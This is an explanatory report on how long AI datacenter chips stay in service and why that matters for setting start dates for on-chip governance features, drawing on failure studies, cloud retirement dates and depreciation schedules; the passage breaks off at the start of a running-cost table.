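# How long AI chips stay in service, and when governance features must be designed in

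## Why chip lifetimes matter for governing AI

An accelerator is a datacenter chip built for AI work. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Running a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of the individual multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor.

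Governments already use AI chips as a point of control. The United States, for example, restricts their export to China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, unlike data and algorithms, which are easily copied across borders. Some proposals go beyond controlling sales and would build a feature into the chip that reports its location or limits what its owner can do with it. But chips sold without the feature keep working for years, so the date it first ships largely determines which chips a later rule that relies on it can cover.

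### Many chips from few makers

Training a leading AI model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers as it processes enormous amounts of data, which requires many chips. US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so a run of that size would take one H100 about 1,600 years. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about six days at peak speed, and longer in practice, because no cluster runs at its peak. According to O'Gara and colleagues, frontier developers typically train on more than 100,000 H100s, and the computation used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade.

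Chips differ in power, so a plain count of them misleads. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100. The research institute Epoch AI calculates a chip's H100-equivalents in its database *AI Chip Sales* by dividing the chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's. ("8-bit" means that each number takes up eight binary digits, and "dense" means that the rate excludes any speedup from skipping zeros.) By this measure, Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100s. Other number formats can give different ratios, so a figure in H100-equivalents should come with its number format. The ratios are also based on published specifications, and performance on real workloads may differ.

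According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, measured by dense 8-bit performance. About half of the 2025 computing went to research and training, and the rest went to inference, or running finished models, for around a billion users.

The installed stock is all the accelerators in service at a given date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. If chips take one quarter to go from delivery to operation, about 16 million of these were in service by then, or about 12 million if they take two quarters. The sales estimates are also uncertain, with most of Epoch AI's ranges spanning a factor of about two.

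A handful of companies design nearly all of this hardware. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments for the last quarter of 2025, again measured by dense 8-bit performance: 2.96 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, and between 132,000 and 226,000 each from AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A factory equipped with these machines costs tens of billions of dollars, which keeps newcomers out.

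This concentration makes governance easier. If Nvidia and Google alone had built a governance feature into every chip they shipped that quarter, it would have covered about 87 percent of the computing power in Voronoi's count. But Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that China's investment in its own chip industry could reduce the concentration before the more demanding features are ready.

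### What a chip could report or enforce

An on-chip mechanism is a feature in a chip, its board or its firmware (the low-level software stored on the device) that reports, proves or limits how or where the chip is used. Such features are common elsewhere in computing. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised applications. For AI chips, four functions recur in proposals, and they are at very different stages of development.

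Location verification is the furthest along. A server at a known position sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a reply signed with its own key, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds puts the chip at most 1,500 kilometres away. This estimate is crude, but it is often enough to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country. Nvidia does not sell a location lock, but it offers a free software service, Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their own machines. Wccftech reported at its introduction that the service indicates which country a chip is operating in.

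Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, but on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it will require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that this was a change of position for a company that had opposed tighter controls. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far. Even if each were equivalent to three H100s, together they would make up 1.5 percent of all the computing power sold by the end of 2025.

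Accounts conflict over whether chipmakers could meet a legal mandate for location checks. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandate in one bill "potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of that bill, recalls Nvidia's engineers and staff saying in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

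A chip can also prove facts about its software through a process called attestation. The chip measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result with a key rooted in the hardware, and a remote service compares the result with the expected values. Nvidia already includes attestation in Fleet Intelligence. It confirms that a GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. Proving which model a developer trained on thousands of GPUs, and with what data, is much harder, and Ansari classes it as still needing research and development.

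Counting computation would let an inspector check a developer's claim about the size of a training run. The H100 has counters for operations and memory traffic, but its designers meant them for debugging. Ansari judges them weak against a determined owner, who can access them through the firmware. Meters that resist tampering by the owner have been proposed but not built.

The strongest function is "offline licensing", in which a chip would need a valid licence to operate and would use up that licence as it worked. In one design, a chip whose licence has run out drops to 1 percent of its performance. Intel has sold a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks processor features for a fee. No maker is known to ship an AI accelerator that stops working without a government's permission, and Wccftech reported that Nvidia's location software contains no kill switch.

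### Why the start date matters

A chip's circuits are fixed when it is manufactured. Firmware updates allow some retrofits, but they cannot add a tamper-resistant counter to a chip built without one. Each year's shipments therefore limit what a regulator can ask for later. The start date is the date from which new chips carry the governance mechanism, and legacy chips are those shipped before then without it.

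Fleet Intelligence already shows such a divide between generations. It monitors Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100's generation) as well as the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it offers attestation only on the newer two. An Nvidia official said in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* that Blackwell has more security features for attestation, and that the company was looking into options for the older chips. This gap could arise without any decision to exclude the H100, because its design was finished before those of the newer chips.

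It makes sense to start governing a technology early, while people can still change it cheaply, but at that stage they cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

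With AI chips, acting early and waiting are both risky. One early proposal, which grew out of a request for comment by the US export-control agency, would have capped the speed at which a chip exchanges data with chips outside an approved group, to prevent anyone from assembling a large training cluster from exported parts. Researchers have since found ways to train across chips with about a hundredth of the usual connection speed. If the cap had been built into chips when it was first proposed, it might by now burden ordinary users and only slightly hinder the people it was meant to stop. But O'Gara and colleagues argue that new hardware takes so long to reach commercial production that research on these mechanisms cannot be purely reactive. They would rather build a set of tools that governments can later choose whether to use. Collingridge similarly recommended keeping the technology flexible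 and limiting the harm a mistake can do. This works only to the extent that designers can build a general-purpose feature now and leave the rules for later, which is easier with a signing key than with a speed limit.

### Four meanings of "lifetime"

How much a late start costs depends on how long legacy chips last, and people use "lifetime" for at least four different things.

- Time to failure is how long a chip runs before it breaks beyond repair.
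- Service life is the time from a chip's installation until it is switched off for good, whoever owns it by then.
- Accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's cost in its accounts.
- Frontier lifespan is the time from a chip design's release to the last top-ranked AI model trained on it.

A chip's service life can differ by years from how long it physically works and how long its owner depreciates it. An owner may retire a working GPU because a newer one does more with the same electricity, or keep using one that was fully depreciated long ago. Service life determines whether a legacy chip is still part of the installed stock.

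### Stock and flow

The installed stock is the number of chips in service. Shipments add to it and retirements reduce it. Suppose a fleet of 100 chips doubles every year and, for simplicity, no chip retires. The last two columns show the legacy chips' share of the fleet if the mechanism arrives at the start of year 1 or a year later.

| End of year | Chips added that year | Fleet | Legacy share, start in year 1 | Legacy share, start in year 2 |
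|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 400 | 800 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 800 | 1,600 | 6.25% | 12.5% |

Growth quickly reduces old chips' share of the fleet. At the end of any year from the second on, three quarters of the fleet is less than two years old. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the real stock even if chips lasted forever. This shrinking share helps anyone who starts late, but the legacy chips remain in service, and a year's delay doubles their number from 100 to 200.

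In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI expected that year's spending to support roughly two- to threefold growth in computing capacity. If the starting stock is 20 million H100-equivalents, one more year of shipments without a governance mechanism would add between 20 and 40 million, or roughly 12 to 23 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

The dilution also depends on growth that may not continue. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the owner in the example bought only replacements after year 2, the legacy share would fall no faster than old chips retired, and service life would matter far more than in the table.

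Anyone setting or judging a start date starts with how long accelerators stay in service. Company accounts and replacement decisions give indirect evidence of this. Service life and growth together give the uncovered share, which is the part of the installed stock without the mechanism. It includes both legacy chips and new chips from makers who do not take part. The next questions are what those chips could still do and how many of them a retrofit or a buy-back could deal with. Policymakers can then count back from a target date to the design freeze, when a new chip's features can no longer change without delaying it, and check a deadline in a bill, the US Chip Security Act, against the result.

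## Finding out how long accelerators stay in service

The ideal evidence would be a list of chips with the date each entered service, the date its last owner switched it off, and why. No large AI company publishes such a list. The H100 went on sale in late 2022, so even the oldest are only about four years old, and nobody has yet observed a fleet of them through its full service life.

Estimates therefore rest on partial evidence. Failure studies are the most reliable, since researchers count events in machine logs, but they show how long chips can last rather than how long owners keep them. Retirement dates from supercomputer centres and cloud companies are a closer measure of service life, but a chip that leaves one owner may go to another, and those second owners are the least documented.

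### Faults that stop a job and faults that kill a chip

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, a large language model released in 2024, on 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training, 47 of them planned and 419 unexpected. It attributes 148 of the unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs, 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips beside the processor) and 48 to other GPU problems. The paper gives the 148 as 30.1 percent of unexpected interruptions, but its counts for all causes add up to 419, so the share is 35 percent.

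A widely quoted failure rate of 9 percent a year comes from these figures. Faulty GPUs and memory caused 220 interruptions in 54 days, or about 1,490 a year. Dividing that by the number of GPUs, 16,384, gives 9 percent. Shilov's Tom's Hardware article, *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, presented this as the annual failure rate of the processors and tripled it to get 27 percent over three years.

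But a GPU can interrupt a training run without failing permanently. The GPUs in a run work in lockstep, so a fault in one can force the whole job to restart, even if that GPU needs only a reset. Meta's staff had to step in significantly just three times in the 54 days, and automation handled everything else. The paper gives no count of the GPUs that technicians later replaced, so the share of Meta's H100s that failed permanently could be anywhere from close to zero to about 9 percent a year, or 11 percent if every GPU-related interruption was a permanent failure.

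*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) uses system logs to count errors and chip replacements on Delta, a supercomputer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Delta's 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) logged 14,821 critical errors in 895 days. Staff replaced four of them, all because they would no longer start up. The machine's 608 H100s logged 1,821 critical errors in 146 days, and staff replaced two, both for memory faults. In one typical incident, a small control processor on an A100 stopped responding and the user's job failed. Staff stopped sending new work to the server, and a reboot fixed the problem 23 hours later.

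A much smaller and older fleet had a similar record. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running language models on 128 second-hand V100s, which Nvidia announced in 2017. The operators logged 58 incidents, and 50 needed only a restart or reboot. The other eight were permanent failures of five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU.

To compare fleets of different sizes, one divides the number of events by the number of chips and by the years of observation.

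| Fleet | Observed for | What counts as an event | Events | Events per 100 GPUs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Unexpected interruption | 419 | 17 |
| | | Interruption from a faulty GPU or its memory | 220 | 9 |
| Delta, 448 A100s | 895 days | Critical GPU error | 14,821 | 1,350 |
| | | GPU replaced | 4 | 0.4 |
| Delta, 608 H100s | 146 days | Critical GPU error | 1,821 | 750 |
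| | | GPU replaced | 2 | 0.8 |
| DumpsterCluster, 128 V100s | 1 year | Any incident | 58 | 45 |
| | | Any part replaced | 8 | 6 |
| | | GPU replaced | 1 | 0.8 |

"9 percent a year" and "under 1 percent a year" can both be correct. The higher figure counts GPU faults that stopped a training job. The lower one counts GPUs that had to be replaced, so it is the only one of the two relevant to service life.

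The low rates are based on very few replacements, though. Four replacements among Delta's A100s are compatible with a true rate between 0.1 and 0.9 percent a year, at 95 percent confidence. For the H100s, with two replacements in under five months, the range is 0.1 to 3 percent. Delta's chips were also used less heavily than Meta's. Its A100s were busy about half the time, and its H100s, which were still new to the system, only about a fifth.

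A few bad machines cause a large share of errors and interruptions, which is another reason not to treat error counts as counts of permanent failures. When Cui and colleagues excluded the GPUs with the most errors, the average time between errors on a server rose from 67 hours to 190. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), which covers a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, traces 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven servers. That job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, compared with 3.8 for the Llama 3 run, counting eight GPUs to a server.

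Some published failure rates are much higher. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, mentions one or two GPU failures a week on the 384 GPUs that trained the language model BLOOM, or 14 to 27 percent a year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM figure of 2 to 5 percent a month for hardware failures in its AI clusters, many of which needed a repair by the vendor. Neither figure separates GPUs that failed permanently from those that returned to service, and IBM's covers hardware in general. The figures are useful for planning how many spare servers to buy, but they are little help in estimating service life.

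Even if 9 percent of chips did fail each year, most would keep running for years. If a constant fraction *f* of chips fails each year, the fraction still working after *n* years is (1 − *f*)^*n*. At 9 percent, 75 percent of chips survive three years and 57 percent survive six. At 1 percent, 94 percent survive six years. The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that the failure rate stays constant.

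### Titan's third year

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran the supercomputer Titan, which had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, from 2012 to 2019. Titan is the best-documented case of a large GPU fleet aging, and the failure rate of its GPUs varied substantially over that period.

Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that Titan had about one GPU failure every seven days in its early years, compared with a projected one a day. That is 0.3 percent of the GPUs a year, as low as any rate at Delta. Failures began to rise in July 2015, and at the worst point Titan was losing 12 single-GPU servers a day. At that rate, 23 percent of the GPUs would have failed in a year.

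Oak Ridge, Nvidia and the computer's maker, Cray, eventually found a manufacturing fault on the card that carried the GPU. The GPU chip was sound, but technicians could not easily repair the card, so they had to replace the whole unit. Nvidia had stopped making the K20X, and it took until July 2017 to locate or manufacture enough units to replace 9,500 GPUs, about half the fleet. Nvidia used a model based on age, position and heat exposure to pick the GPUs most likely to fail next. This matters for governance as well as reliability because a maker can keep producing an old design as spare parts after officially ending production, and those spares would lack any feature that the old design lacked.

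In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues (2023) analysed the 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22 percent) failed. In 3,093 cases the GPU had a memory error that it could detect but not correct, and in 1,127 it lost contact with the rest of the server. Both were signs of failing resistors on the card. Failures clustered around an age of 3.5 years, and the memory errors also had a separate, later cluster.

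The other 78 percent did not all survive for seven years, because Oak Ridge removed thousands of ageing GPUs before they could fail. Nobody knows how long those would have lasted. Statisticians call such cases "censored". A GPU that staff removed in working order after four years shows only that it would have lasted longer than four years.

*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) uses this method on more than 100,000 GPU-years of data and finds that reliability depended heavily on how well each GPU shed its heat. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads the study's survival curves for the bottom third of Titan's cabinets, where cooling was best because cold air entered from below. More than 95 percent of GPUs there survived three years. At six years the figure was above 90 percent for the lowest positions and above 60 percent for the highest. Goedecke chose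 the coolest part of the machine to separate GPU lifespan from the effects of bad cooling, so these numbers are closer to a best case than to an average.

The A100 data from Delta cover about two and a half years, and Titan also looked nearly faultless at that age. A low failure rate in young chips is good evidence that they don't burn out in a year or two, but it cannot rule out a shared defect that appears in the fourth year.

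### When owners switch old chips off

Failures did not end Titan's service. It was still the twelfth-fastest supercomputer in the world when Oak Ridge retired it in 2019, according to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019). The operations manager, Stephen McNally, described its components as seven years old, although about half the GPUs were replacements by then. Oak Ridge had already installed a faster machine, Summit, with 27,648 V100s. Summit ran from 2018 to 2024, and Goedecke found no sign that the laboratory had to buy a second set of GPUs for it.

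Cloud companies announce in advance when they will stop renting out a type of chip. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, has done this for several generations of chips. *On GPU Depreciation* (ornncompute) gives the retirement dates. The ages below start from Nvidia's public announcement of each chip.

| Chip | Announced | Azure retirement date | Age of the design |
|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | November 2014 | August–September 2023 | 8.8 years |
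| P100 | April 2016 | August–September 2023 | 7.4 years |
| P40 | September 2016 | August–September 2023 | 7 years |
| V100 | May 2017 | September 2025 | 8.3 years |

ornncompute puts the V100's age at about 7.5 years, which implies a later launch date. The choice of starting point matters more than it seems to, because the age of a design is not the service life of a chip. A cloud company goes on buying a chip for some years after its launch, and the last ones it installs serve the shortest time. Suppose Azure had bought its V100s evenly from 2018 to 2020. The average chip would have gone into service in the middle of 2019 and served a little over six years. The design's age is therefore an upper limit for service with the first owner. It is no limit at all on total service life, since the chips may have gone on to someone else.

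Amazon's cloud business, AWS, appears to keep chips at least as long. According to Goedecke, its chief executive claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, so the oldest could have been nearly six years old. Goedecke cautions that AWS might have had a stock of unused A100s to replace those that failed, in which case a server could have stayed in service even if several of its original GPUs did not.

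Google has said that it has eight-year-old TPUs running in production at "100% utilization". This shows that an accelerator can still be in heavy use after eight years, but not what fraction of the TPUs from that year are still running. A single rack would make the statement true. Google and AWS also benefit when investors believe that their chips last. Still, both companies are making specific claims about their own machines.

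The end of software support gives owners another reason to retire a chip. CUDA is the software that programs use to run on Nvidia's GPUs, and version 13.0, released in August 2025, dropped support for Volta, the V100's generation. Azure's retirement date for the V100 was the following month. Owners can keep using an unsupported chip with an older version of CUDA, but new software may not run on it, and the inconvenience grows with every release. This is a strong reason for a large cloud company with many customers to retire the chip, but it hardly matters to someone who runs one model on a private cluster.

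### Second jobs and second owners

A chip that is too slow for one job may be good enough for another. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* follows an imagined A100 that trains large models from 2021, answers users' queries quickly from 2024, and moves in 2026 to bulk work where speed matters less. It puts the chip's useful life at six to seven years. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* proposes nearly the same sequence, with two years in each role. Both describe what a sensible owner would do, and neither includes a count of chips that have gone through all three roles, but Azure's retirement dates make the sequences believable.

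Demand could also fail to appear. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, from the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, doubts that buyers will want old chips in the numbers that will come onto the market. An H100 stops being worth running once its electricity and cooling cost more than the market will pay for its output, whatever condition it is in. Cheap electricity or a shortage of new chips puts that day off. (Rental prices are the best test of this, and the next section takes them up.)

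DumpsterCluster describes retired V100s that together could serve LLaMA-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. The paper's subtitle gives their price as $60 each, which a university group or a small company could afford. Chips reused this way no longer appear in cloud providers' records, and no one knows what share of retired accelerators is reused like this and what share recyclers shred. The low price might reflect plentiful supply, weak demand, or both.

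Repair also extends service lives, but the evidence is similarly patchy. Technicians reworked Titan's GPUs three times, twice on their mechanical assembly and once on their circuit boards. The fault that nearly ruined the machine was in resistors, which are among the cheapest parts on the card. Oak Ridge replaced whole units because that was practical for a flagship machine with warranty-like support from its suppliers. An owner who could not buy a replacement would have more reason to attempt the repair.

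Service life matters most in China, because of American export controls. *GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned collection of research notes, cites a February 2026 analysis by the newsletter ChinaTalk that assumes a three-year life when comparing the cost of computing in China and the United States. ChinaTalk acknowledges in a footnote that the hardware can last much longer, and that three years may just be when upgrading becomes worthwhile. Where new chips are scarce, owners have good reason to keep old ones running, so chips probably stay in service longer in China than in the United States. This is an inference from owners' incentives, and no published count of Chinese chips confirms it.

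### Where the three-year limit comes from

Shilov's article also spread the much more pessimistic claim that a datacenter GPU in heavy use lasts one or two years, or three at most. Many later discussions of AI spending repeat this claim.

Shilov took the claim from a social-media post by Tech Fund, a pseudonymous investor, who was quoting an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Shilov acknowledged that Tom's Hardware could not verify the person, but thought the claim had merit because modern GPUs give off 700 watts or more. Goedecke found similar screenshots in Tech Fund's older posts, some of them credited to Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer investors' questions. If this quotation also came from Tegus, the speaker was probably a real Google employee with an incentive to sound certain. The quotation doesn't include a failure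 count, fleet size or chip model.

The Llama 3 run allows a rough test of the claim. If half of all H100s failed within two years at a steady rate, about 820 of the run's 16,384 would have failed in 54 days. Meta recorded 268 interruptions from GPU problems of every kind, including those fixed by a restart. Delta's replacement rates are even further from the claim, and if AWS's account of its A100s is accurate, the three-year maximum is false for that chip. However, the test assumes a steady rate, and the architect may have meant that chips wear out suddenly in their third year. Something like this happened on Titan at 3.5 years, but a defect caused it and most of the GPUs did not fail.

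More charitably, the architect may have been describing when Google prefers to replace a GPU in its most demanding work. Three years is plausible for that first use, but almost no evidence supports it as a limit on how long the chip will keep working.

### What old chips cannot tell us about new ones

Most of the long-lived chips above drew less power than today's. Titan's K20X drew about 235 watts, a third of the H100's 700. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs draw even more, and the company sells them in liquid-cooled racks of 72. Higher power could shorten a chip's service life by making it run hotter, since heat was the main predictor of failure on Titan. But good liquid cooling could keep a 1,000-watt chip cooler than a 235-watt chip at the top of one of Titan's cabinets. Liquid cooling also adds pumps, seals and pipes that can fail. There is no long-run data on how these effects balance out.

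Memory is a more specific worry. Cui and colleagues found that an H100 on Delta had an uncorrectable memory error about once in ten years of operation, compared with once in 32 years for an A100. They attribute this mainly to the H100 having 2.4 times as much memory, and suspect that lower voltages and taller, harder-to-cool memory stacks contribute. Both chips replace failed rows of memory with spares, but can do so at most 512 times. Eight replacements failed on the H100s in under five months, while none failed on the A100s in 895 days. Using up spares is a form of wear, and newer chips have even more memory to protect. The H100s did better in other respects. Their control processors produced only three errors, compared with 3,857 on the A100s.

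Early failures may be more common in new designs. According to *GPU Useful Life*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimates that 15 percent of installed Blackwell GPUs have to go back to the maker. If that is right, the returns are a serious cost for buyers but have little effect on service life, because such faults appear early and the maker repairs or replaces the unit. A high return rate in the first months is also weak evidence about how many GPUs will fail in year six.

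Liquid-cooled racks may change reuse the most. An old V100 can run in an ordinary air-cooled server, but a GPU from a liquid-cooled rack depends on that rack's power supply, cooling and connections. It may only be practical to resell the whole rack, which only another datacenter can house. There would then be fewer small second owners, and racks might stay where they are and be used for less demanding work, as the reuse models suggest.

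### A low, a central and a high estimate

Each estimate here is the age by which about half of the chips installed in a given year would be out of service, counting use by every owner. The estimates are judgements, and someone with access to a large company's replacement records could quickly improve on them.

The low estimate is 4 years. It would apply if the newest racks develop a shared defect at about the age Titan did, and owners scrap the affected GPUs instead of repairing them. It could also apply if owners short of electricity replace working chips with more efficient ones and nobody wants the old racks. A much shorter estimate would contradict the record of the A100.

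The central estimate of service life is six years. Summit ran for six years, the average V100 at Azure probably served about that long, and AWS was apparently still using all its A100 servers as the oldest approached that age. Some chips will fail early and others will go to a second owner. The estimate assumes these effects cancel out, because data on both groups is lacking.

The high estimate is 9 years. Azure offered the K80 until the design was almost nine years old, Google's eight-year-old TPUs are still in use, and second-hand V100s were serving a large language model nine years after Nvidia announced the chip. Service lives this long would be typical only if new chips stayed scarce or old ones found plenty of buyers. New chips may already be scarce in China, so an estimate for chips there should start closer to 9 years than to 6.

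## Reading depreciation schedules and replacement decisions

Several of the largest cloud companies spread the cost of their servers over six years, which matches the central estimate of service life above. This is weak support for the estimate, because an accounting life is a company's forecast of how long it will use the equipment itself, and a longer forecast raises the profit it reports today.

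### One chip, one sum

Most companies use straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount to every year of a machine's accounting life:

annual charge = (purchase price − expected resale value) ÷ accounting life

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip with no resale value. Depreciated over four years, the chip adds $10,000 a year to the company's reported expenses. Depreciated over eight, it adds $5,000 a year. The company has paid $40,000 either way.

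Depreciating a chip over a longer life postpones the expense without removing it. After year four, the four-year schedule has no charges left, while the eight-year schedule still has four of $5,000 each. If a company buys the same number of chips every year, the two schedules eventually produce the same total expense each year. A company whose purchases keep growing always has more new chips than old ones, so it reports higher profits on the longer schedule for as long as the growth lasts.

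Extending the estimated life partway through lowers the annual charge more than assuming the longer life from the start. If the company starts with four years and extends the life to six after two, it has $20,000 left to depreciate over four years, so the annual charge falls from $10,000 to $5,000. Had it assumed six years from the start, the charge would have been $6,667. The difference arises because accounting rules apply a new estimate only to future years, so the jump in profit after an extension overstates the effect of the longer life.

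### What the companies assume

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Changes and context |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 to 6 years | From 3 to 4 years in January 2020, to 5 by 2023, to 6 in January 2024, then back to 5 for some equipment in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | 6 years | Up from 3 or 4 years before 2023 |
| Microsoft | 6 years | Up from 3 or 4 years before 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | Up from 4 to 5 years, in January 2025 |
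| Oracle | 5 or 6 years | Extended since the period when 3 or 4 years was common |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | Longer than two other AI clouds, Lambda (5) and Nebius (4) |

Amazon's recent figures come from its 2025 annual report, which edgar.tools reproduces. SiliconANGLE gives the 2020 change and the useful lives at Alphabet, Microsoft and the AI clouds as of November 2025. Oracle's range comes from Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026), which reviews the schedules of the companies with the largest datacenters ("hyperscalers"). Microsoft may have changed its schedule again since November. PYMNTS published *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* in July 2026, but "data center lifespans" could refer to buildings rather than servers.

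Most of the extensions came before the boom in AI spending. According to SiliconANGLE, Amazon made its 2020 change because it found it could still earn money from servers after their third year. Ordinary processors were improving more slowly by then, and a company with millions of customers could usually find some use for an old machine. The companies then applied the longer lives to AI chips, a different kind of hardware.

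In early 2025, Amazon and Meta revised their estimates of equipment life in opposite directions. Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five, citing the faster development of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence and machine learning". Meta (2025) assessed its servers and network equipment and raised its estimate to 5.5 years, which it expected to reduce its depreciation for the year by about $2.9 billion. Hudson Labs puts the resulting gain in net income at $2.59 billion, or $1.00 a share.

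In these figures, the companies group their GPUs with ordinary servers and network switches, some of which age far more slowly, so none of the figures is the life of an accelerator alone. Alphabet's accounts, in a copy published by edgar.tools (2026), show that servers and network equipment make up about 60 percent of its technical infrastructure, but they do not list chips separately.

### Burry's charge and the replies

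In late 2025, Michael Burry, the investor featured in *The Big Short*, accused the hyperscalers of stretching these lives to overstate their profits. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Cooper is not persuaded. Under both American and international rules, an asset's useful life is the period over which a particular company expects to use it, so two companies with different plans can give different lives for the same chip and both be right. Resale value also narrows the gap between their annual depreciation charges. A company that plans to sell a $40,000 chip for $16,000 after three years should record $8,000 a year in depreciation. A company that plans to scrap the same chip after six years should record $6,667 a year, only a sixth less, even though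 it uses the chip for twice as long.

If a company overestimates how long equipment will last and retires it early, it must record the remaining cost as an expense at once. Amazon recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges on equipment that it decided to retire early, around the time it shortened its server lives. These charges are better evidence of service life than the depreciation schedule, because they result from a decision to stop using real machines. They don't show how many of those machines were accelerators.

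Cooper accepts part of the criticism, though. International rules require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset separately, such as an aircraft's engines and its frame, but American rules do not. When short-lived chips share a schedule with longer-lived equipment, the depreciation charge in the early years can be too low even if no one has been dishonest.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a different answer in November 2026, when he argued that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal thinks this leaves Burry's question open. A chip may still work after losing most of its value, and it may be a poor investment even if its accounting life is sensible. Rajgopal wants investors to have separate evidence on whether a company depreciates its chips too slowly, whether it spends enough to keep up with rivals, and whether its chips earn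 more than they cost to finance.

To find out how much an outsider can learn, Rajgopal reconstructed the make-up of Meta's fleet of AI chips from public data and published the assumptions in a spreadsheet. Meta is a good subject because its accounts are easier to read, since it does not rent computing power to other companies, and because it has disclosed more about its chip numbers than its rivals have. But any such reconstruction tracks purchases better than retirements, because companies announce large purchases and seldom announce when they retire chips. The estimated age of the fleet therefore depends on an assumption about retirement, which is what someone estimating service life wants to find out.

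An accounting life is still useful evidence of the first owner's plans. People with access to internal records chose it, auditors reviewed it, and setting it too long or too short causes problems. The lives in the table make it implausible that these companies expect to discard most of their servers after two years. But they don't put an upper limit on service life or show how long a second owner might use the chips. Even if Burry is right about the profits, the chips could still run for eight years.

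### Keep the chip while it earns its running cost

Once a company has bought a chip, the purchase price should not affect whether to keep it running, because that money is spent either way. The company should keep the chip running as long as it brings in more than switching it off would save. This is the case when *r* × *u* is greater than *c*, where *r* is the hourly rent, *u* is the share of hours in which someone rents the chip, and *c* is its hourly running cost.

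The costs below are for a server with eight A100s. Nvidia rates such a server at up to 6.5 kilowatts. The maintenance, networking and software costs come from *Rearchitecting the Datacenter Lifecycle for AI*, a study of datacenter planning by Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues. The study lists these costs for an H100 server, and those for an A100 server should be similar. Cooling and power conversion add 30 percent to the electricity used, the top of the study's range for modern sites. The electricity price of 8 cents a kilowatt-hour is deliberately high, twice the study's upper figure.

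| Running cost | Per server, per year | Per A100, per hour |
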